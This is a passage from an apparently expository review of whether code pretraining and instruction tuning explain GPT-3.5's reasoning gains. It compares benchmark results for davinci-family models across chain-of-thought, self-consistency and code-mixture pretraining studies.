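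code-davinci-002 (52.1%) to text-davinci-002 (35.0%): a loss of 17 points

Instruction tuning lowered the score, even though text-davinci-002 scored at least 19 points higher than davinci. A researcher who compared only those two models might have credited the gain to instruction tuning.

Nobody can credit the 36 points to code alone, because OpenAI also changed the text, the amount of compute and the training system between the two base models. The figure also reflects prompting as much as ability. Wei and colleagues cite earlier results in which the largest GPT-3, fine-tuned on similar problems and given a calculator, solved 33% of GSM8K. It reached 55% when a second model scored its candidate solutions. So GPT-3 could learn to solve far more of these problems than it solved when prompted with five examples.

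The 17-point loss is easier to interpret because the two models share their pretraining and differ mainly in FeedME. The loss is about four times as large as chance would normally produce on 1,000 questions. Wei and colleagues also found a 16-point loss between the same two models, with different examples in the prompt.

### Answers with and without written steps

Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting by comparing two versions of a prompt. They wrote eight arithmetic problems with solutions and put them before each test question. One version showed only the final answers to these examples, while the other included a few sentences of working before each answer. The questions and the models stayed the same, so any difference in the score came from the written steps.

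On GSM8K, adding worked steps to the examples raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 19.7% to 63.1%, text-davinci-002's from 15.6% to 46.9%, and that of the largest version of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The base model, code-davinci-002, led its tuned descendant, text-davinci-002, by about four points when the examples showed only answers, and by about 16 when both models wrote out their working.

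These results also help explain HELM's scores of 52.1% and 35.0%, which are far too high for prompts that show only answers. Wei and colleagues mention that GSM8K's training examples contain reasoning steps. HELM's five examples probably included those steps, even though its designers had mostly left chain-of-thought prompting for later.

The Google team also tested why the steps help. When they replaced the working in the examples with a row of dots, PaLM scored 17.7%, no better than with answers alone, so producing more text was not enough to raise the score. Putting the working after the answer did not help either (18.0%), which suggests the model relied on the steps to reach its answer.

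PaLM scored 21.7% on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before the answer, compared with 56.5% when it wrote full sentences. Much of the benchmark's difficulty apparently lies in turning a story into the right calculation, which makes it less obvious why practice with a formal language such as Python should help.

Arithmetic mistakes do not explain why text-davinci-002 did worse than its base model, code-davinci-002. With a calculator evaluating the models' equations, code-davinci-002 rose to 65.4% and text-davinci-002 to 49.6%, so the gap stayed at about 16 points.

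The loss extended to common-sense reasoning. Wei and colleagues compared the two models on ten benchmarks, five on arithmetic and five on common sense. Code-davinci-002 scored higher on all ten, whether the examples in the prompt showed only answers or included the steps. Its average lead was 3.8 points with answers only and 9.0 points with steps.

In one common-sense test, models judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one about a soccer player being "out at third". With written reasoning steps, code-davinci-002 got 98.5% right and text-davinci-002 got 82.4%. On questions about dates, they scored 64.8% and 52.1%. They were almost level at turning a request into a series of robot actions, at 88.3% and 87.5%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the written steps lowered both models' scores by four to six points.

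The gap may be wider because tuning made text-davinci-002 less likely to imitate the reasoning in the examples. A base model continues whatever pattern the prompt sets, which helps when the pattern is a good solution. The scores fit this explanation but do not test it. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) also reports that code-davinci-002 reasoned more consistently than text-davinci-002 in early trials on games and planning problems, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

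### davinci could already reason in steps

Part of Fu and colleagues' argument for code training was that davinci could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. An early version of the Google paper had already cast doubt on this. Wei and colleagues ran most of that version's experiments on PaLM and LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, but they also tested davinci as a check. Writing out the steps helped davinci too, and its results were comparable to LaMDA's.

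In May 2022, about seven months before Fu's team published its analysis, Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested several GPT models on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. In the table below, the scores for davinci and text-davinci-001 come from their experiments, and the scores for the two newest models come from Wei and colleagues. The score for code-davinci-001, an earlier Codex model, comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). All three teams used the same eight examples.

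| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| code-davinci-001 | Not reported | 59.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 33.8% | 91.7% |

Written steps raised davinci's score from 8.1% to 44.3%, although OpenAI had given it no dedicated code training. Its reasoning ability was weak compared with code-davinci-002's but clearly present, so davinci too differed from the newer models only in degree.

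The two-by-two calculation from the previous section can also be used on these scores to check whether tuning did more for the newer base. With written steps, tuning lowered the older base's score by 7.5 points and the newer one's by 4.5, a difference of only 3 points. With answers alone, it raised the older base's score by 5.9 points and lowered the newer one's by 10.2. So there is no sign that tuning brought out more reasoning in the newer model, at least when the prompt contained examples. But code-davinci-002 was so close to 100% with written steps that tuning could hardly have raised its score.

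Instruction tuning hurt accuracy when the prompt contained worked solutions but improved it a great deal when the prompt contained none. Kojima and colleagues tested models without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question and letting the model write its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a second prompt to get the final number. With this method, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001 solved 47.8% of the MultiArith problems, compared with 19.0% for davinci.

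Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's MultiArith score by 61 points, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the same model went from 10.4% to 40.7%. The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no phrase at all. The 21-point gap between "Let's think" and the full phrase is larger than text-davinci-002's loss on GSM8K from tuning. Kojima and colleagues did not report this test for code-davinci-002, so their results don't show whether tuning also helped this newer base model when the prompt had no examples.

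Their paper shows how easily researchers could misread these comparisons at the time. Following OpenAI's documentation, they wrote that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differed in their tuning data, which ran to October 2019 and June 2021 respectively. A reader would naturally have credited the jump from 47.8% to 78.7% to better tuning data. The model index later showed that the two models also had different base models, and the two dates fit those base models' training text quite well.

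### Code models that reasoned poorly

OpenAI trained both code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 on code, but the newer model reasoned much better, so the presence of code cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tested both with the same prompts. When prompted to reason in written steps, code-davinci-001 solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems and code-davinci-002 solved 60.1%. On a task that involved giving the last letters of four words, they scored 7.8% and 70.4%. The newer model may have seen more code or better code, but it may equally have gained from any of the other changes.

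On MultiArith, code-davinci-001 beat davinci by 15 points, and code-davinci-002 beat code-davinci-001 by another 37. The 15-point gap would be a fair estimate of what code training contributed if code-davinci-001 was roughly davinci with added code training, but OpenAI never documented how it made the model. The two scores also come from different papers. LaMDA scored 44.9% on MultiArith in one paper and 51.8% in another, so several of the 15 points could come from differences in method.

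LaMDA is a better comparison for code-davinci-001, which OpenAI had specialized in code, because Wang and colleagues tested both models. They describe LaMDA's training data as web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Some of the web documents may have contained code, but LaMDA was not a code model. Code-davinci-001 scored one to eight points higher on five of six arithmetic tests, while LaMDA led on the sixth, GSM8K, by 17.1% to 14.6%. LaMDA also led by about nine to twelve points on four tests of common sense and science knowledge.

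The older Codex model might have had more ability than a single attempt could show. Wang and colleagues developed a method to look for it, called self-consistency. The model answers the same question 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common final answer wins. If a₁ to a₄₀ are the final answers, the method selects the answer a with the largest value of

1[a₁ = a] + 1[a₂ = a] + … + 1[a₄₀ = a]

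where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The method works because different correct solutions lead to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. A model that gets the right answer in only 15 of its 40 attempts still wins the vote if no wrong answer appears more than 14 times.

Voting raised code-davinci-001 from 59.5% to 82.7% on MultiArith, so it could solve many problems that it missed on a single attempt. On the harder GSM8K, it reached only 23.4% with voting, while code-davinci-002 reached 78.0%. Voting widened the gap between the two models there from 45 to 55 points, so the older model probably needed more than a better way of choosing its answer.

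HELM's other code model, the fairly small code-cushman-001, did no better. Liang and colleagues write that code models consistently outperformed text models on reasoning, but that result came mostly from code-davinci-002. Only code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 scored above 16% on GSM8K or above 40% on the two sets of puzzles, so code-cushman-001 must have scored no higher than that. It was also far behind at programming, writing fully correct programs for 2.6% of the coding problems in APPS, compared with 10% for code-davinci-002. Extra compute cannot explain the scores of such a small model, but they were too low to support a strong claim about code.

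Size seems to be necessary as well. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps lowered the GSM8K score of a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%. They also tested three sizes of PaLM, a family whose training data included source code. With written steps, the score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, while the 62-billion model's rose from 9.6% to 29.9% and the 540-billion model's rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. If Google trained all three on the same mix of data, as is usual within a family, the smallest model had the same share of code in its training data as the largest but did not benefit from writing out steps.

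The code models scored lowest on HELM's two legal tests, where both Codex models got 0%. One test uses questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, where a random guess has a 20% chance of being right. A model that guessed would miss 100 such questions in a row about once in five billion attempts, so a score of 0% is almost no evidence of how well the models reason about law. The models probably did not write their answers in the form the scoring software expected, or something went wrong in the test itself.

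### Familiar formats and shortcuts

High scores can mislead too, because a model may earn them through something other than reasoning. Practice with nested brackets helps on Dyck, and a model gets that practice from ordinary program code. This could account for part of code-davinci-002's success. Such practice does not guarantee a good result, though, since text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, had the same pretraining, and scored 21 points lower.

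BIG-Bench Hard, another popular reasoning test from 2022, has a similar problem. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the test's 23 tasks came from a collection of more than 200. The selection excluded tasks on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater, tasks without a human score, and tasks that were hard to mark automatically. When researchers asked for the answer directly, GPT-3 and PaLM both fell short of the average human on the remaining tasks. As with GSM8K, these results do not show what the models could have done with written steps.

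Some of the tasks also have shortcuts. In one, the model reads a list of drawing commands and has to name the shape they produce. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the answer is "triangle" whenever the list contains three line commands, so a model can get it right without working out the shape. Code-trained models may have an extra advantage here, since such commands are common in web pages and software. By 2025, the test was also too easy for the leading models. The newer benchmark was designed to avoid shortcuts where possible, and its problems have longer texts and many more steps.

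## Does code in the training data improve reasoning when nothing else changes?

Code can improve reasoning, but the gains are narrower than the comparisons of OpenAI's models suggested. In small models trained to test this, more code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into formal notation, but it also tended to lower scores on general knowledge and some language tasks. A large 2026 experiment found that replacing other training data with programs tends to lower mathematics scores slightly.

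### Replacing text or adding to it

Researchers who train models that differ only in their share of code have to decide whether to replace ordinary text with code or to add code on top of it. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried both options. In their "competitive" setting, code replaces text. If N is the total number of training tokens and m is the share of code, a model trains on

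code tokens = m × N

text tokens = (1 − m) × N

In their "additive" setting, the amount of text, T, stays the same and the total grows to

N = T / (1 − m)

The models without code trained on 132 billion tokens of text. With a 25% share of code, the competitive model trained on 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text. The additive model kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added 44 billion tokens of code.

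The two designs can lead to different conclusions about the same code. Code contains few facts about geography, so replacing a quarter of a model's text with code will probably lower its score on a geography quiz, while adding code and keeping all the text may leave the score unchanged. But the additive design has its own confound, because the model with code trains for a third longer in this example, which could improve its arithmetic whatever the extra data contained.

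Petty and colleagues therefore also trained text-only models on the larger totals. Comparing these with the additive models shows whether 44 billion tokens of code help more than 44 billion further tokens of text. This again tests the effect of replacing text with code, but with more data overall.

### Gains in the early experiments

The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024, mostly supported the idea that code helps, but few of them changed only the code.

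The baseline in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is PanGu, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 100 gigabytes of text. The researchers trained a model of the same size on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The table shows accuracy in percent on their four general reasoning tests.

| Test | Text only | Text and code |
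|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Law | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 |

The paper concludes that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning. The model with code beat a text-only model five times its size on three of these four tests. But the gains are small, and the largest is the least certain because the two models may differ by only one logic question. Answering 8 of 22 questions correctly would give a score of 36.4%, and answering 9 correctly would give 40.9%.

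Petty and colleagues count about 42 billion training tokens for the model with code and 26.5 billion for the baseline. The experiment added code to the training data but had no text-only model trained for the same length. The two models also used different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 130,044 and 40,000 entries.

Ma and colleagues also tested chain of thought, which Fu's team had attributed to code training. They put a ready-made chain of reasoning into the prompt and measured how much it helped. On science questions, it raised the text-only model's score by 22.8 points and the code model's by 24.2. On analogies, the gains were 37.3 and 36.7 points. The code model was therefore hardly better at using written reasoning. Because the models were given the reasoning, the test does not show whether code helps a model write good reasoning itself.

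When the team added code only to the instruction tuning data, the 2.6-billion-parameter model did better on logic and law than one tuned only on text instructions, but worse on science and analogies. The only clear improvement was on questions about code. The team concluded that developers who want better general reasoning should add code during pretraining.

In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether code teaches a model to keep track of things as they change. Predicting what a program will do requires remembering the current value of each variable. They gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 changes, such as taking the car out of Box 0 and putting a plane in. The models then had to state what each box contained.

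They compared published models with versions that had trained further on code. Code Llama, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens. Its 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions tracked the boxes consistently better than Llama 2 did. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek also improved after training on 2 trillion more tokens. The smallest Llama pair showed little difference, and once a box's contents had changed, neither model beat random guessing among the objects mentioned with that box.

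These pairs are closer matches than davinci and code-davinci-002, but the code models had more training as well as more code, and no comparison model had trained on an extra 500 billion tokens of plain text. Kim and colleagues also tested models with extra mathematics training, which brought marginal gains at best. At 34 billion parameters, for instance, accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%. So further training on structured material does not automatically improve tracking, though some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, which could also explain the weak effect.

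Petty and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this period, with two settings and five training runs for every mixture. They fine-tuned their models to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas that record who ate what. The test sentences contained familiar phrases in new positions. For example, a model might have seen "on the mat" attached only to the object of a sentence and then had to handle it after the subject.

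On the harder sentences in a simplified version of this task, accuracy rose with the share of code. The best-fit line rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 in the additive setting. The additive models also beat text-only models trained for equally long, so the extra training cannot explain the gain.

Multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. When code replaced text, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. Beyond that point, the models may have seen too little text to understand the questions well.

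DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested whether training on code prepares a model for mathematics. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained first on code and then on mathematics solved somewhat more math problems than one trained first on general text.

### Pure code and hard mathematics

These studies counted a broad range of material as code. A file on GitHub may contain long comments, and a programming tutorial may be mostly explanation. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) even included markup such as HTML, the language of web pages. If a model improves after training on such a mixture, the explanations may have helped as much as the programs.

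In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, with standalone programs in one and documents that mix code with explanation in another. They stripped the comments from the programs, then trained models with and without them, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. When they left the programs out, they used more data from the other six domains to keep the total number of training tokens constant.

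The main model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many parts. Its average mathematics score was 14.38% lower when the training data included standalone code. Its score was 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47.16% lower on the harder OlympiadBench, but 0.4% higher on GSM8K, the school problems. These figures appear to be relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%.

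The team repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows their accuracy in percent, first with standalone code and then without. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, no experts | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
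| 1 billion parameters, no experts | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

These results match the main model's on MATH-500, where all four models did better without standalone code, but reverse them on OlympiadBench, where all four did better with it. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistent with the main model's. Averaged over all the mathematics tests listed for each model, scores were only about one to two points lower with code. The experiment is good evidence that standalone code does not improve mathematical performance in general, but much weaker evidence that it does serious harm.

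Part of the loss probably came from having less mathematics in the training data. If code made up 20% of the data, removing it would increase the share of every other domain, including mathematics, by a quarter. The comparison is therefore partly between code and more mathematics, and more mathematics is naturally better preparation for a mathematics test. This also makes the result easier to reconcile with Petty and colleagues' gains in arithmetic, since their code replaced general web text.

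Zhao and colleagues then looked for other data that might improve reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text and used it to find the most code-like passages in their mathematics data. These were typically solutions with labeled steps, indented lines and intermediate results. In one example, the task is to find every integer n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1, and the solution simplifies the problem under a series of headings.

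The team replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with such passages, without increasing the total amount of mathematics. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, and the MATH score by 23.17%. The GSM8K score fell by 6.29%, perhaps because its simple problems don't need so much structure. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

The selected passages were also more than five times as long, on average, as the texts in the MATH dataset. The benefit could therefore come from fuller explanations as much as from a code-like layout. Either way, it came from mathematical text that a classifier had picked for its resemblance to code, so code was not needed to produce it.

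*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) also found that worked reasoning is useful in pretraining. It compared models pretrained on a trillion tokens each. The best model trained with reasoning-style data improved on the baseline by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. A large, varied collection of this data helped more than a small, high-quality one.

The best proportion of reasoning data may be modest, however. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, split between general web pages about mathematics and worked solutions. They did not test code. The model's loss on solutions to GSM8K problems, where lower is better, was 1.785 with no worked solutions in the training data, 1.608 when they made up 20% of it, and 1.768 at 50%.

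The loss rose sharply, to 7.513, when the model trained only on worked solutions. That model had repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times, so it had little chance to learn anything general. When the total amount of worked solutions stayed the same, the model did best if its training data included them from the start.

### Costs in language and knowledge

Training on code can hurt performance outside mathematics and other rule-bound tasks. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models to turn active English sentences into passive ones. Unlike translation into logical formulas, this task produces ordinary language, and accuracy fell as the share of code rose. This happened even in the additive setting, which adds code without removing any text, so missing text cannot fully explain the drop.

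More code also lowered scores on questions about general knowledge, implied meanings and the shared roots of words. Across a broad collection of multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code made results more varied and improved the top quarter of them, but did not significantly change the average. The paper calls code "on balance helpful", which fits the gains on the best tasks better than the average.

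Ma and colleagues report "almost" no harm to other abilities, which seems to understate the losses. On DuReader, a test in which models find answers in Chinese passages, adding code to pretraining reduced the score for overlap with the correct answer from 15.3 to 8.7. Scores also fell slightly on two tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In the *To Code, or Not To Code?* experiments, which used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, code also replaced text. Zhao and colleagues report that about 25% code gave the best overall results in these experiments, while more than 75% severely damaged performance on knowledge-intensive tasks.

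Newer studies confirm that the harm from training on code depends on the task and the model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, without standalone code and 33.9% with it. At 5 billion parameters, the gap was less than two points. The two mixture-of-experts models scored half a point higher with code.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on data containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. In the larger models, average accuracy on common-sense questions after pretraining fell as the share of code rose, with a correlation of −0.98 (−1 would be a perfectly straight downward line). Among these questions, accuracy fell on those about physical situations but tended to rise on those about social situations. Accuracy on science questions after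 instruction tuning rose with the share of code, with a correlation of 0.73.

The correlation measures how consistent the trend is, not how large, and it has a serious confound. As code rose from 25% to 45% of the data, web pages fell from 65% to 25%, and curated sources such as Wikipedia made up the rest. Web pages describe many everyday situations, so cutting their share this much could lower common-sense scores even if the added code did no harm.

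### Which property of code could help

Researchers have suggested that code might improve reasoning because programs set out explicit steps, connect distant parts of a text, require the reader to track changing values, and can fail because of small syntax errors. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) damaged or rewrote code in controlled ways and fine-tuned models on the results to separate the effects of such properties.

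The study began with 120,000 programming tasks, with solutions in ten programming languages, and an equally large set of ordinary instructions. Some changes to the code removed structure, for instance by deleting all the blank space. Others kept the structure but removed meaning, such as by giving variables meaningless names or attaching comments to the wrong lines. A language model also rewrote the solutions as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts or numbered steps in English. In total, the study included 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

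Undamaged code helped, though less clearly outside mathematics and programming. The team compared four versions of each model: the original, one tuned on code, one tuned on ordinary instructions, and one tuned on an equal mix of both. One of the two versions tuned with code came first on 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding and on 64% of the language tests. By chance alone, one of those two would come first about half the time.

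Changing the code's structure did more harm than changing its meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as or better than real code, except for writing programs. Numbered steps in English generally did worst, although they described the same procedures.

This complicates the idea that models benefit simply because programs spell out their steps. If that were enough, the English lists should have worked about as well as the flowcharts. A visible structure may make the steps easier to learn, which would also fit Zhao and colleagues' results with code-like mathematics. But Waheed and colleagues tuned models that had already finished pretraining, which normally includes plenty of code in current models. Their experiment therefore can't show what a model gains from its first exposure to code, only which kinds of tuning data work well in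 models that have probably seen code already.

The evidence for tracking state is more direct, because Kim and colleagues measured that ability itself. Huang and colleagues show that a model can also learn it without code. They invented a world of 64 entities and 8 relations, in which each relation leads from one entity to another. The model had to follow a chain of relations to the right entity. It learned every move separately but saw only some of them inside longer chains. The test chains included moves it had only seen alone.

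Models trained on a mixture of single moves and chains did better than models trained on either alone. The researchers also derived the best balance for a simplified network. If L is the number of moves in a chain and c is the share of moves that appear in the training chains, the best weight for single moves is approximately

w = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × c

If 70% of the moves appear in training chains, w is about 0.54 for chains of two moves and 0.60 for chains of four. Perhaps surprisingly, longer chains therefore require more attention to single facts. If code mainly gives a model practice in following chains, this result would fit the experiments in which too much code displaced useful knowledge. This is only an analogy, because none of the chains came from programs.

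The idea that distant connections in code improve reasoning has been tested the least. Ma and colleagues support it with a diagram of how values pass between variables in a short function, and suggest that such links train a model for long arguments. But no team varied the distance between connected parts of the code. A direct test could compare training on programs that define a function just before using it with training on otherwise identical programs that define it hundreds of lines earlier.

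One test looked at whether training on code made the models better at exact formatting. Logical formulas need balanced parentheses, as programs do, so Petty and colleagues counted how often the models balanced them. More code made almost no difference to the count. The models trained on more code had become better at working out who did what to whom, which is closer to reasoning than to formatting.

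Format may matter more when the output has to follow a technical standard. One example is tool calls, the formatted requests through which a language model operates other software. They consist largely of braces, quotation marks and colons, which are common in code and rare in prose. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that a model trained on 65% code therefore produces them easily. This plausibly explains why code helps with tool calls, but a model can format a request correctly and still request the wrong thing.

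Structured training data can help even when it has no meaning. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) first trained tiny models, with 0.69 million parameters, on streams of abstract symbols that followed rules such as nesting brackets, sorting lists and keeping count, and then trained them on real text. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On encyclopedia articles, a hand-written set of rules lowered perplexity from 5.60 to 5.47, and a set that a language model had improved step by step lowered it to 5.28.

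The improved rules led the other synthetic data by 0.78 to 1.55 after 2,000 steps of training on real text, but by only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000, so their main benefit was faster learning. If the structure in code works the same way, it would help less in a very long training run.

### What carries over to GPT-3.5

These experiments make it plausible that code contributed to code-davinci-002's reasoning, but they cannot show how much. Their results depend on the amount of code, what it replaced, and how much explanation came with it, none of which OpenAI has disclosed for code-davinci-002. Zhao and colleagues' negative result applies to programs without comments. If OpenAI trained on ordinary GitHub files, the data would have included many explanations in plain English, which may have been more useful.

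The most tightly controlled pretraining experiments used models with between 240 million and 5 billion parameters, excluding mixture-of-experts models. Most of these models were probably also too small for the ability that Fu's team wanted to explain, since even PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version gained nothing from writing out its steps on GSM8K. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to test advanced in-context learning.

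It is also not safe to extend these trends to larger models. Kim and colleagues found greater benefits in the larger Llama models, which suggests that experiments on small models underestimate the value of code. But when Fan and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, more code went with slightly better scores at 240 million parameters and clearly worse ones at 1 billion.

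The sizes of the gains are some reason to be cautious about the original hypothesis. code-davinci-002 scored at least 36 points higher than davinci on GSM8K, and none of these pretraining experiments showed a gain from code nearly that large on math word problems. Code may help more in a larger model, or when combined with newer text and more compute.

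## Did instruction tuning add abilities or make existing ones usable?

Instruction tuning mostly made existing abilities usable. With a better prompt or a few examples, the untuned GPT-3 achieved much of the improvement that tuning produced, and on some tasks nearly all of it. But prompting did not close every gap, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training after pretraining can add new abilities, especially when a more capable model supplies the training data.

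### How to tell a new ability from a hidden one

The base model already had an ability if it shows it with good prompting, or at least once in many attempts. If no reasonable prompt or number of attempts brings the ability out, instruction tuning added it.

Kojima and colleagues found that, without examples, davinci solved fewer than half as many MultiArith problems as the tuned text-davinci-001. With eight worked examples, davinci came within four points of text-davinci-001's score without examples, so the untuned model could already do most of what tuning appeared to add.

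To find out what many attempts bring out, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt looks incapable on a single try, but it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

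*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between improving efficiency, where a model more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes, and expanding capability, where it solves a problem the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, "any number" makes expansion almost impossible, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability and would eventually write any solution by accident. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge this problem and use realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

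Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. The measure works best on tasks where guessing rarely succeeds, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

Examples in the prompt raise another doubt, because a model may learn the task from them. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that in-context learning confounds claims about emergent abilities, meaning abilities that models seem to acquire without specific training. It may confound davinci's scores with examples too. A prompt that improved the answers without explaining anything about the task would be better evidence of a hidden ability.

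### What one word did for davinci

In the Fudan study, Ye and colleagues first tested davinci with prompts that ended in the word "Answer". When they removed the word, the share of usable answers fell steeply on most of the datasets they checked, and davinci often gave no answer.

A task description can continue in many ways, such as with a description of another task, but the word "Answer" is naturally followed by an answer. The word contains no information about how to judge a film review or compare two sentences, so davinci must already have had whatever skill it showed when the prompt included the word.

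Ye and colleagues conclude that davinci could not comprehend instructions and that models need training on instructions to handle tasks that depend on them. Their results support this if "comprehend" means recognize a request in whatever form a user writes it. The results don't show that davinci lacked the skills needed to carry out the instructions.

Without examples, davinci gave no usable answers on some of the datasets for picking out names and labeling parts of speech, where the output has to follow a special format. With three examples, far more of its answers met the requirements. Examples did not significantly improve its performance on tasks that depend more on inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They seem to have helped mainly by showing davinci what an answer should look like.

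Tuning did not make every skill usable. text-davinci-001 did poorly at picking out names and labeling parts of speech, but it roughly matched text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 at finding answers in a passage. Ye and colleagues suspect that the result depended on which tasks were in OpenAI's unpublished tuning data. If so, FeedME taught the model less about following instructions in general than its later reputation suggests.

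### How much of InstructGPT's lead a prompt could recover

In the InstructGPT project's best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The small model probably didn't know more than one with over a hundred times as many parameters. It did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The labelers judged whether an answer did what the customer had asked, and GPT-3's answers often didn't, so its knowledge didn't help.

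Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much prompting could help the largest GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before the customer's request. The winning text used examples to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the winning text 71% of the time.

The formula behind OpenAI's reward model converts a preference rate of 85% into a lead of 1.73 points and a rate of 71% into a lead of 0.90. If preferences add up on this scale, two hours of work on a prompt closed about half of InstructGPT's lead. Tuning may have added the other half, or a longer search might have found a better prompt.

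InstructGPT's behavior outside its tuning data also suggests that tuning drew on existing abilities. The data contained little code and little non-English text, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. So the knowledge of code and other languages came from pretraining, while tuning made the model more likely to treat a sentence as a request.

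### News summaries with and without examples

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed comparison, on summarization. It tested three sizes of GPT-3 and three tuned OpenAI models of similar listed sizes on 100 articles from each of two news collections, and three people rated each summary. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 for the CNN/Daily Mail collection, first without examples in the prompt and then with five.

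| Model | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 1.92 / 3.73 | 1.84 / 3.85 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.77 / 3.87 | 1.93 / 4.17 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (davinci) | 2.65 / 3.95 | 3.50 / 4.34 |
| Tuned, 350 million | 4.02 / 3.84 | 4.26 / 4.07 |
| Tuned, 6.7 billion | 4.24 / 4.30 | 4.59 / 4.43 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4.15 / 4.13 | 4.60 / 4.49 |

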